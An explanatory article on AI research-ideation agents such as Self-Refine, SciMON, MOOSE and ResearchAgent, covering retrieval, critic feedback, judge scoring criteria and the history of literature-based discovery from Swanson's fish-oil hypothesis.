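# AI agents that generate research ideas and revise them using evaluator feedback

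## What an idea-generating research agent is

An idea-generating research agent is a system that uses a language model to read scientific papers and propose new research. A person gives it a topic, a paper or an unsolved problem. It returns one or more written proposals, usually after an evaluator has scored or criticised earlier drafts. The evaluator may be another language model, a human expert or an experiment that tests the idea. Many of these systems work on machine-learning research, where a computer can also run the experiments, but researchers have built them for chemistry and biology too.

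Ideation is the stage of research in which people produce ideas and choose among them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for every stage of a research project and finds that, of the stages before writing the paper, ideation has attracted the most tools and is the hardest to verify. An agent can draft thousands of proposals cheaply, but someone still has to decide which of them deserve months of work. The usual approach is to use feedback from judges, though it is unclear whether this improves the ideas or only their scores.

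In this field, a research idea is a proposal written before the work is done. It states a problem, a method and usually a way to test the method. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, represents an idea as o = [p, m, d], where p is the problem, m is the method and d is the experiment design. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a longer template that adds a motivation, worked test cases and a fallback plan. Proposals in that format averaged about 900 words from human experts and nearly 1,200 from a model.

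Systems also differ in how much the person has to supply. Si and colleagues' agent starts from a topic, and ResearchAgent starts from a published paper. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) requires both a defined problem and a specific challenge that current solutions fail to meet.

### One idea from topic to revision

Suppose a researcher has noticed that language models often get the numbers wrong when they summarise reports of clinical trials. (This example, including its papers and scores, is fictional.) The researcher types in the topic "reducing numerical errors in summaries of clinical trials".

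A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next words well. They then train it further to follow instructions. After that the parameters normally stay fixed, so any information specific to a task has to be in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Baek and colleagues write this as y = LLM<sub>θ</sub>(T(x)), where x is the material for the task, T is an instruction template with blanks for that material, θ stands for the parameters, and y is the output text.

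An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its replies. The model only turns a prompt into text, so if it writes a search query, the program runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt.

The agent starts with retrieval, finding relevant papers and placing them in the model's input. Without these papers, the model has only what it learned in training, which stops at some date and may be wrong in the details. In the agent built by Si and colleagues, the model could search by keyword, look up a paper, or fetch a paper's references. The program kept the top 20 papers from each request and stopped at 120. The model then scored each paper for relevance and interest, and the best ones went on to the next step. Many retrieval systems look for papers close in meaning to the topic. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad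 and colleagues, 2025) points out that this keeps the search near well-known clusters of work. Some systems instead follow links between concepts across fields.

For the trial summaries, the agent retrieves a paper showing that wrong numbers are the most common error, another on checking summaries by asking questions about them, and a third on how models misread tables. The generator, the model that writes and revises ideas, then produces a first draft. The idea in this draft is that a model should reread each summary alongside the report and correct any number that does not match. The proposed test is to count the wrong numbers in summaries of 200 trial reports before and after this correction.

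The draft now goes to a critic, a judge that gives written comments as well as a score. Often the critic is the same language model with a different prompt. Here the critic gives the draft 2 out of 5 for novelty and makes three comments. The first is that rereading is an obvious remedy that others have surely tried. The second is that a model that can see its own summary while checking it may simply confirm what it wrote. The third is that the proposed count would miss a number that is correct but attached to the wrong group of patients.

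The generator uses the draft and the comments to write a new version. In this version, the model turns every number in the summary into a question ("How many patients in the placebo group left the trial early?") and answers it from the report without seeing the summary. The experiment counts numbers attached to the wrong thing separately, and it includes plain rereading as a baseline, a simpler method the new one has to beat. The critic raises the novelty score to 4.

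The cycle could run again, though designers usually limit the number of rounds. The demonstration system in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) allows at most three. At this point nobody has checked any real summaries, and the rise from 2 to 4 is only a change in one judge's rating of a text.

### Three uses of feedback

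In the example, feedback is used to revise one idea. The generator receives the old draft and comments on what is wrong with it. The model's parameters do not change, so the next project starts from the same generator. Systems differ in how they organize critique and revision. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) compares a model that critiques and revises its own idea two to four times in a row with one that writes two to four separate critiques and merges them before a single revision. A revision can also use newly retrieved papers or the results of an experiment. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, examined 35 research agents and found that in most of them the evidence and reasoning behind a change are in a prompt that the program later discards, so the next round starts from the new text without a record of why it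 changed.

Selection does not require the judge to write comments. The generator writes many ideas, the judge scores or ranks them, and the program keeps the top-rated ones. Keeping only the highest scorer out of n is called best-of-n selection. Si and colleagues had their model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5%. They expanded these into full proposals and ran a five-round tournament in which a model compared proposals in pairs and each win earned a point. The program used the results to sort the proposals and did not pass them back to the generator. In the trial-summary example, the agent would draft hundreds of remedies for wrong numbers and give the researcher the top one unrevised. The result can be no better than the best draft, and it will be worse if the judge ranks a weaker draft above it.

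Many systems combine revision with selection. Some keep a handful of candidates, revise them all, drop the weakest and repeat. Shahhosseini and colleagues note that this can permanently discard an unusual idea that looks poor early on, unless the system keeps a tree of alternatives and can return to them. In *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025), a "mentor" model questions the generator over several rounds and then accepts or rejects the idea.

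The remaining use is training, which changes the generator itself. The judge's score becomes a reward, the number that a training procedure tries to increase by adjusting the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues build their reward mainly from three equally weighted parts: a model judge's score, agreement with what a real human-written paper proposed, and overlap with the papers that paper cited. Training gives the generator no critique to read, only many small parameter changes that make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The effect therefore carries over to new topics, along with any bias in the judge's scoring. The critic's bias against rereading affects one proposal about clinical trials during revision, but as part of a reward it could lead the generator to avoid self-checking methods on every topic.

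### What judges score

Most scoring forms cover some version of four qualities.

| Quality | Question for the judge | In the trial-summary example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How different is this from existing work? | Others already check summaries with questions. Does hiding the summary add enough? |
| Feasibility | Can a team do this with the time, people and equipment it has? | The reports are easy to get, but someone must verify thousands of numbers by hand. |
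| Significance | If it works, how much does it matter? | A wrong dose or dropout rate could mislead a doctor. |
| Expected effectiveness | How likely is it to beat current methods? | The model may misread the same table twice. |

The answers depend on standards that the form must state. Si and colleagues defined feasibility as what a typical computer-science PhD student could do in one to two months, with generous access to commercial models but little computing hardware of their own. A large company would score the same proposals differently. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), the judge is prompted to score significance assuming the idea works, and to ignore novelty. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) adds a fifth quality, groundedness, which is high when every core claim traces back to a named paper or result.

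Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. The further an idea departs from earlier work, the less evidence there is that it will succeed, and the more likely it is to need data or tools that nobody has yet. A small extension of a known method is safe but may not matter much. The researcher could make the trial-summary idea more significant by extending it to all medical documents, but then 200 reports would no longer be an adequate test. Kong and colleagues cite a benchmark, IdeaBench, on which many models score above 0.6 for novelty but below 0.5 for feasibility.

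Novelty and feasibility do not always conflict, however. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers' scores for the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07 (−1 would mean perfect opposition). The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85), the study's closest measure to significance, and with novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A feedback loop that optimizes for this kind of overall score therefore does very little to favor practical ideas.

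### Judged novelty and earlier work

The fictional critic was impressed when the method began answering questions without seeing the summary. That step has a real precedent in chain-of-verification, a 2023 prompting method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft, and answers them without seeing it. Si and colleagues used this method as the sample proposal in their instructions. If retrieval had missed the chain-of-verification paper, the critic could easily have given a 4 to an idea whose central step was already published.

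Judged novelty, or how new an idea seems to a judge, is different from whether earlier work already contains the idea. Checking the latter requires a search, and the result depends on where one looks. Liu and colleagues score each proposal three times, against all the literature in their database, against papers from before a cutoff date, and against papers in the same field. A method can be new to medicine but already routine in web search. *LigBench* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence, giving 30% of the weight to a model's own estimate of novelty and 70% to a measure of how closely the idea resembles retrieved papers. Resemblance is only a proxy for whether earlier work contains the idea, since two papers can describe the same mechanism in different terms.

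A well-argued verdict on novelty may still be wrong. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that human experts had already judged. The models' written reasons closely matched the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, and that human experts' evaluations contradicted those ratings.

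### Why ideas are hard to judge

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can test a research proposal until someone builds it. When a proposal is scored, its value is therefore "only weakly observable", as Kong and colleagues put it. To see how much a judge misses by reading only the text, Li and Chen assembled 26 pairs, each with a version of an idea that had been carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and giving it access to retrieved papers did not prevent this. The sample is small, but the mistake is easy to make because the tested version reflects what went wrong in the laboratory, while the rewrite can be polished without that constraint.

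Human experts are not a reliable standard for judging research ideas. Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two groups and found that the groups agreed on the best and worst ideas 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for finished papers in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to another, ICLR, in 2024. Finished papers include results, which probably explains much of the gap. However, Baek and colleagues reported strong agreement between researchers who scored ideas derived from their own publications.

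Carrying out the idea would test it more conclusively but take longer. At one to two months per project, three rounds of revision with a real experiment in each would take three to six months, and drug research can take years. The result also depends on the skill of whoever did the work, so a failed experiment does not always mean a bad proposal. Designers therefore rely mostly on quick substitutes, above all language models that score the text. These substitutes allow rapid feedback, but they also make over-optimisation possible, in which a system keeps raising a judge's score after the score has stopped tracking the quality its designers wanted.

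## From linking papers to revising hypotheses, 1986 to 2023

The idea of generating hypotheses from published papers is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He ran no experiments and found the connection by comparing the titles of published articles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne et al., 2019).

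Swanson began with articles on Raynaud's. A few of them reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red cells did not bend easily, according to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool. He then searched the literature on these blood properties for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. There he found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

One literature therefore linked Raynaud's (A) to blood viscosity (B), and another linked blood viscosity to fish oil (C), but nobody had linked A to C. Swanson called this kind of connection "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for more such connections became a field called literature-based discovery. This reasoning produces only a guess, because thick blood might accompany Raynaud's attacks without causing them, in which case thinning it would not help.

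DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, tested fish oil in 32 patients. Each took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

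Swanson presented the trial as support for the method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989). The medical case has not grown much stronger since. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Swanson's search produced a new hypothesis worth testing but did not establish a treatment.

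### Too many links

Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that finds the terms shared by two sets of article titles. The user can name two topics and ask what connects them, or name one topic and ask what else it might be linked to. The second kind of search is closer to generating ideas, but its main problem is that it returns far too many possible links.

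Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used nearly 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, and linked any two terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. Some terms were linked to a huge number of others. "Blood", for example, appeared in 17.5% of the records. Any term linked to one of these common terms is only two steps away from most of the others.

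To find the informative links, Wren scored each pair of terms by how much more often they appear together than chance would predict:

MIM(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If each term appears in 10% of records, chance alone would put both in 1% of them. If they actually appear together in 3%, the score is 3. For an indirect link from A to C that passes through t shared terms, Wren took the weaker of the two scores at each shared term and averaged the results:

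S(A, C) = (1/t) × Σ min[MIM(A, B<sub>n</sub>), MIM(B<sub>n</sub>, C)]

This moved vague terms such as "females" and "development" away from the top of the list, but it also lowered fish oil's rank for Raynaud's, from 1,025th on a simple count of shared terms to 1,512th on the new measure. A researcher reading down either list would have had to reject more than a thousand candidates before reaching fish oil.

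In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count only about 25 specific hypotheses published from such analyses, mostly by the people who develop the tools. They also illustrate the trade-off between novelty and likely success. If one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too, but a specialist would think of that without a program.

The field also had no good way to tell whether its methods worked. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, criticises developers for testing new systems mainly on their ability to rediscover the same few links, especially Swanson's. The main alternative is to hide all papers after a certain year and check which pairs of terms later appear together, but most of those pairs are meaningless, such as Ebola virus and professional burnout, which appear together in MEDLINE. These systems lacked an evaluator that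 could read a proposed link and assess whether it made sense. Language models offered an inexpensive one, and *SKiM-GPT* has since used a model to evaluate links that a literature search finds.

### Self-Refine

A language model can also criticise its own writing. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this into a general procedure in which one model M writes a draft, comments on it and revises it. With x as the task and ‖ meaning that one text follows another in the prompt, the steps are:

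- **Draft:** y<sub>0</sub> = M(p<sub>gen</sub> ‖ x)
- **Criticise:** f<sub>t</sub> = M(p<sub>fb</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>t</sub>)
- **Revise:** y<sub>t+1</sub> = M(p<sub>refine</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>0</sub> ‖ f<sub>0</sub> ‖ … ‖ y<sub>t</sub> ‖ f<sub>t</sub>)

Each p is a different set of instructions with worked examples. The revision prompt contains all the earlier drafts and comments, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the feedback meets a stopping condition or after four rounds.

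The model is instructed to point out particular faults and propose a fix for each. Given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, it might comment that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would give the answer directly. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

Madaan and colleagues tried the procedure on seven tasks, none of which involved research ideas. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. On a task that required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. Most of the improvement in code came in the first round. Drawing more samples does not seem to explain the gains, since human evaluators preferred ChatGPT's refined outputs even when comparing them with four separate first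 drafts.

Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 solving 92.9% of the problems without revision and 93.1% with it. Revision added little because the models had trouble finding errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five percentage points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code. They traced 94% to feedback that put the error in the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix, and 6% to poor revision of the draft.

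A model can notice a missing baseline by reading a research proposal, but it may have no way of telling that the proposal rests on a false assumption, which can look just like a true one.

### SciMON

*SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) applied revision to research ideas, using published papers as feedback. Wang and colleagues wanted to go beyond linking pairs of concepts, which leaves out the goals and constraints that scientists care about. SciMON takes a short description of a research problem and a "seed term" to focus on, and returns an idea in a sentence or two. They built it from 67,408 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, using software to split each abstract into a problem and a proposed solution. They tested the system on papers from 2022.

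The system first retrieves "inspirations", which can come from three sources: solutions that earlier papers proposed for similar problems, neighbours of the seed term in a network of methods and tasks extracted from the whole collection, and the reference list of the paper that the problem came from. Using the reference list assumes that a user could supply a similar one. A language model then drafts an idea from the problem and the inspirations.

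The program next compares the draft with earlier work. It converts each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of two ideas by the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The program finds the 20 ideas in its collection most similar to the draft. If any of them scores above 0.6, the program adds them to the prompt and tells the model to make its idea significantly different. The loop repeats until every score is below 0.6.

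In one example, the problem was where to divide a stream of speech so that a program can translate it as the speaker talks. SciMON's first draft proposed a model that predicts pauses. After one round of revision, the idea combined acoustic and linguistic features and adapted to different speakers. After two rounds, it was "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", with attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. The actual 2022 paper proposed a module that gradually accumulates acoustic information and detects each boundary as it arrives. SciMON's final version has more components than its first but is hardly clearer about why they would solve the problem.

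In the first of several human evaluations by Wang and colleagues, six NLP experts rated ideas for 50 problems as helpful or unhelpful, after being told not to expect breakthroughs. They found 73% of GPT-4's ideas helpful when its prompt included a few example ideas, and 66% when the prompt also included neighbours from the network of methods and tasks. A follow-up study applied a stricter test by comparing these ideas with those in the real papers. In 85% of comparisons, the real idea was significantly more novel and technically detailed, and in the other 15% it was ambiguous or lacked context.

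Another study tested the novelty loop itself by having five annotators compare revised ideas with the originals. For the version that used solutions to similar problems, they judged 88.9% of the revisions substantially different after one round, but only 55.6% more novel. A second round further increased the novelty of 57.8% of the remaining ideas. The annotators did not have to judge whether the revised ideas were more likely to work.

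The revisions were longer, and many added the same fashionable elements: adaptive models, graphs, and the fusion of several data sources. One proposal was for "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". Wang and colleagues describe many of the ideas as superficial recombinations of common concepts, and warn that the loop depends on the quality of retrieval. Results were more encouraging in a small biochemistry trial, where two experts rated 80% of the best version's ideas as helpful and 45% as better than those in the real papers.

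### MOOSE

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*, built a system called MOOSE for social science. It looks for a problem in a collection of web pages, mostly news, Wikipedia articles and business reviews, so a person does not need to specify one.

The design follows how Yang and colleagues think a social scientist works, and it resembles Swanson's method. One of the published papers they used as a model started from news about facial recognition payment and added herding, people's tendency to copy those around them. Its hypothesis was that customers are more likely to pay by facial recognition if the customers ahead of them did.

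MOOSE generates a hypothesis through a chain of prompts. It first finds a research background in a web page, then searches the titles of other pages for possible inspirations, since reading every page in full for each background would be impractical. It extracts useful passages from the pages it selects. A "suggestor" then proposes ways to combine the background and the inspirations, and a "proposer" writes the hypothesis.

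Yang and colleagues add three kinds of feedback to this chain:

- **Present-feedback** is the cycle of criticism and revision from Self-Refine, with three separate critics. They check whether the hypothesis fits reality, whether it is novel and whether it is clear, and the proposer uses their comments to rewrite it.
- **Past-feedback** goes back to an earlier step. It is hard to tell whether an inspiration is any good until it has led to a hypothesis, so the system waits for the critics' comments and then chooses its inspirations again.
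- **Future-feedback** passes extra material forward, such as the reasons for choosing a background or the suggestor's preliminary ideas. It is closer to planning than to feedback in the usual sense, because nothing has been judged yet.

When ChatGPT wrote the past-feedback, it tended to criticize the inspirations as not relevant enough. The system then chose more closely related ones, and the hypotheses became less novel. Yang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's comments with their own fixed rule that less related inspirations are likely to give more novel hypotheses. The past-feedback results therefore test this human-written rule, not a model's ability to learn from later steps.

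Three doctoral students in marketing rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. The baseline used a single prompt to generate a hypothesis directly from a web page with the same model, GPT-3.5.

| Version | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.58 | 2.28 | 2.63 |
| Full MOOSE, no present-feedback | 3.22 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| After two rounds | 3.58 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
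| After four rounds | 3.75 | 3.20 | 3.37 |

Before revision, MOOSE gained novelty but lost validness, which is how well raters thought a hypothesis reflected reality. Two rounds of criticism raised both. The next two rounds improved validness a little more, but novelty fell. The final helpfulness score was still modest. On the students' scale, a 3 meant that a researcher would have to rework most of the hypothesis, and a 4 meant that it needed only minor changes.

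This is better evidence for revision than SciMON's, because the raters scored more than novelty, but there were only three of them. One student rated all 400 hypotheses and the other two rated 104 each, and their novelty scores matched exactly only about a third of the time. They judged validness by reading the hypotheses, and nobody collected data to test them.

### Difference and value

SciMON's threshold tests only how different an idea is from the papers the program retrieves, not whether the idea is any good. A useless idea would pass easily if it were unlike those papers. A small change to a well-known method might fail even if it halved the errors, though the model could get it to pass by adding a few components.

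In a test of MOOSE without feedback, giving the proposer randomly picked inspirations was enough to raise novelty scores. GPT-4, acting as an evaluator, scored the resulting hypotheses 2.96 for novelty, against 2.82 when GPT-3.5 chose the inspirations. Yang and colleagues attributed the increase to the random passages having little to do with the background.

Poor retrieval can have the same effect. MOOSE's novelty critic could search a small set of survey papers. For one hypothesis, about the sale of "blind boxes" whose contents are a surprise, the search returned a paragraph about language models. The critic noted that this was unrelated but still called the hypothesis novel. When Yang and colleagues removed the surveys, GPT-4's novelty scores for the final hypotheses rose slightly. They explain that the search rarely found anything similar, so the critic tended to treat the lack of a match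 as a sign of novelty.

An obvious remedy is to add other criteria, as MOOSE did with its reality critic and ResearchAgent did the following year with a broader panel of reviewers. But a model that judges validness from memory may give higher scores to familiar ideas. GPT-4 gave hypotheses from published social science papers 3.70 for validness and the baseline's hypotheses 3.95, though many of the baseline's did little more than rephrase a web page. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's scores partly reflected how often it had seen similar text. A model scoring this way could easily have marked down the 1986 hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, because nobody had yet written about the two together.

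## ResearchAgent and its reviewing agents, 2024

Baek and colleagues first posted ResearchAgent in April 2024. It uses fifteen language-model reviewers, five for each part of a proposal (the problem, the method and the experiment). The reviewers score and criticise their part, and the generator then rewrites it. By comparison, MOOSE used three critics, and SciMON revised its ideas only for novelty. Other groups were already using ResearchAgent as a baseline for their own systems when Baek and colleagues published it in 2025 at NAACL, a conference on language processing.

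Baek and colleagues modelled ResearchAgent on three things they think human researchers rely on: close knowledge of related papers, broad knowledge of concepts in other fields, and peers who criticise drafts.

### Reading around one paper

The program begins with a core paper, usually a heavily cited one, and finds papers that it cites or that cite it. There are usually too many of these for the model to use well (the core papers in the experiments had 87 references on average), so the program keeps the ones whose abstracts most resemble the core paper's.

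The model is given just the titles and abstracts of papers, so it lacks details that appear only in the body, such as the conditions an experiment needed or the variants that failed.

Papers that cite one another also tend to come from the same field. To bring in ideas from elsewhere, Baek and colleagues built a store of entities, or named concepts such as a disease, a technique or a piece of software. They ran BLINK, an existing program that finds mentions of entities and gives each one a standard name, on the titles and abstracts of 50,091 papers. The store records how often each entity appears and how often each pair appears in the same paper, much as Swanson's successors did with terms in MEDLINE. If "database" is common in medical papers but rare in papers on blood disorders, the store can suggest it to someone working on blood disorders.

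### Choosing the outside concepts

Let E be the set of entities in the core paper and its neighbours. The program wants the k entities outside E that are most probable given E. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate c given E is proportional to the probability of c multiplied by the probability of E given c. Baek and colleagues also assume that entities occur independently of one another, which turns the second term into a product:

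score(c) = P(c) × Π<sub>e in E</sub> P(e | c)

P(c) is the share of papers that mention c, and P(e | c) is the share of those papers that also mention e. The program takes the k candidates with the highest scores.

Swanson's fish-oil problem is a useful test. Suppose the starting papers contain only two entities, Raynaud's syndrome and blood viscosity, and the store covers 10,000 papers. The counts below are invented.

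| Candidate | Papers | Also mention Raynaud's | Also mention blood viscosity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scleroderma | 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0002 |
| Hypertension | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 |
| Fish oil | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0.005 × 0 × 0.2 = 0 |

Scleroderma, a disease that often causes Raynaud's, ranks first. Hypertension appears in more papers with the two starting entities, but its score is lower because it also appears in many other papers. Wren's measure made a similar correction for words like "blood".

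Fish oil scores zero because no paper mentions it together with Raynaud's. With dozens of entities in E, few candidates would appear with all of them, so a program would have to replace zeros with small numbers. But even if one paper had mentioned fish oil and Raynaud's together, fish oil would score only 0.00002 and still come last. The formula gives higher scores to concepts that already appear alongside everything in the starting papers, whereas Swanson was looking for one that had never appeared alongside the disease. It is better suited to borrowing a familiar tool from a neighbouring field than to finding a connection that no paper has made.

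BLINK also makes mistakes, especially with abbreviations. Its developers built it for general text, and it found only about three entities per paper. The suggested entities included the London, Midland and Scottish Railway for a core paper on small language models, or "LMs", and Virtual Network Computing, which has the same initials as the fly's ventral nerve cord, for one on the fruit fly's brain. The generator's prompt includes a warning that some entities may be irrelevant.

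### Problem, method, experiment

The generator writes the proposal in three steps, and the prompt for each step includes what it has already written. If L stands for the core paper, its neighbours and the chosen entities, the steps are:

- **Problem:** p = LLM(T<sub>p</sub>(L))
- **Method:** m = LLM(T<sub>m</sub>(p, L))
- **Experiment:** d = LLM(T<sub>e</sub>(p, m, L))

Each T is a different prompt template. At every step the model also writes a rationale, and the rationales for the problem and method go into the later prompts. This keeps the parts consistent, but a badly chosen problem then shapes everything after it. Baek and colleagues describe no step in which a flaw in the experiment leads the generator to reconsider the problem, whereas MOOSE could replace its inspirations in response to the critics' comments.

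The ResearchAgent paper illustrates the value of the entity store with a core paper on the fruit fly. That core paper labels the cell types in the first complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fly's brain, and reports that the strength of connections varies surprisingly between flies. The suggested entities included the gene-editing tool CRISPR and two genes, PINK1 and Parkin. ResearchAgent proposed to study how differences in wiring affect learning and memory. Its experiment would assign flies to groups, map and compare their connectomes, test their memory for smells, edit the two genes with CRISPR, and then measure what changed, including by mapping the connectomes again.

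The three parts fit together well, and the entities clearly contributed to the method. However, mapping a connectome in this detail requires slicing up the brain and imaging the slices with an electron microscope, so researchers cannot map a fly, test its memory and then map it again. They could use different flies for each stage, but then they would not know the wiring of the flies whose memory they had tested before the edit, and the method depends on that comparison. A fly neuroscientist would notice this problem quickly, but it is much harder to notice from a set of abstracts.

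### Fifteen reviewers

Each part of the proposal has five reviewing agents, and each agent covers one criterion.

| Part | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Problem | Clarity, relevance, originality, feasibility, significance |
| Method | Clarity, validity, rigorousness, innovativeness, generalisability |
| Experiment | Clarity, validity, robustness, feasibility, reproducibility |

No reviewer estimates how likely the method is to beat existing ones. The closest criterion is validity, which for a method means that it is sound and suits the problem.

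A reviewer receives the part under review with its rationale, any earlier parts, and the titles and abstracts of the core paper and its neighbours. It returns a short review, suggestions for improvement and a rating from 1 to 5. Because the reviewers do not search for more papers, the one that scores originality can compare the problem only with the papers the generator already had and what the model learned in training. The published templates also instruct every reviewer, whatever its criterion, to focus on how clearly the part is described. That instruction may be left over from the clarity template, but if Baek and colleagues used the templates as printed, all fifteen scores may partly reflect clarity.

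The generator's prompts include the same criteria that the reviewers use. Under these criteria, the problem should be original, clear, feasible, relevant and significant, and the method and experiment should have the qualities listed in the other two rows of the table.

Baek and colleagues wanted the reviewing agents' ratings to match those of human researchers, but human ratings are expensive, so they collected only a few. For each criterion, researchers with at least three publications scored ten ideas from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then used these ideas and scores to write a description of what each score means, and the reviewing agents use the descriptions as their scale. For originality, a 2 means slight variations on known studies, a 4 means a unique challenge clearly distinct from earlier work, and a 5 means a new direction for research. Of five human annotators who checked the descriptions, two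 agreed with them strongly and three moderately.

Before this step, the distribution of GPT-4's scores was skewed and differed from that of the human scores. Afterwards the two distributions were much more similar. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4's judgement improved, because a judge could give the right number of 3s and 4s to the wrong ideas. The descriptions also leave the hardest part to the model, which still has to decide whether a problem is a slight variation or a unique challenge.

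In pseudocode, with R as the number of rounds, the whole system looks like this:

```
papers   = core paper + most similar citation neighbours
entities = top k outside entities for these papers
idea     = []

for part in [problem, method, experiment]:
    draft = write(part, idea, papers, entities)
    repeat R times:
        reviews = []
        for criterion in criteria[part]:
            reviews.add(review(draft, criterion, idea, papers))
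        draft = revise(draft, reviews, idea, papers, entities)
    idea.add(draft)

return idea
```

Baek and colleagues do not say whether the generator finishes revising one part before it starts the next. The pseudocode is written as if it does, which fits one of their examples, where the experiment uses the component names from the revised method.

The same example illustrates how revision can change a proposal. The core paper describes a simple way to help a model answer questions by finding relevant facts in a database and adding them to the prompt. ResearchAgent proposed extending this to many languages and to images as well as text. Its final method has six components, including "Interconnected Multimodal Knowledge Orchestration" and a "Prompt Learning and Optimization Nexus". Several are upgrades of components from an earlier draft, which appear only as unexplained initials. The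 method description begins with refinements "to address the requirements for innovativeness, clarity, and generalizability", which are three of the five criteria for methods. The generator has evidently responded to its reviewers, but the result is harder to follow than the core paper's abstract, and it is hard to tell which of the six components is the main idea.

### The experiments

Baek and colleagues sampled 300 core papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific literature. The most common fields were computer science, medicine and engineering. All the papers had more than 20 citations and were published after 1 May 2023. The version of GPT-4 used in the experiments was trained on data up to April 2023, so its training data could not have included them.

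The main comparison was between three versions of the system. One read only the core paper, the second added related papers from the citation graph, and the full version added entities as well. The versions differ only in what the generator reads, so comparing them does not test the reviewing agents.

Ten researchers in computer science, medicine and biology, from the United States and South Korea, rated a total of 150 ideas that ResearchAgent had generated from the researchers' own papers. Each idea consisted of a problem, a method and an experiment, which they rated on fifteen criteria in total. They could search the web, and on average they rated nine ideas an hour, or about seven minutes per idea. GPT-4 also scored the ideas on the same criteria.

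Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the full version of ResearchAgent highest on every criterion, and they chose its ideas most often when comparing ideas in pairs. The entities helped most with originality and innovativeness. The full version also ranked first in a separate test without the reviewing agents, which only GPT-4 scored.

GPT-4's average scores with different reading material were as follows.

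| Reading material | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core paper, related papers and entities | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| Random entities instead | 4.41 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| No entities | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Random papers instead of related ones | 4.35 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| No related papers | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Core paper only | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

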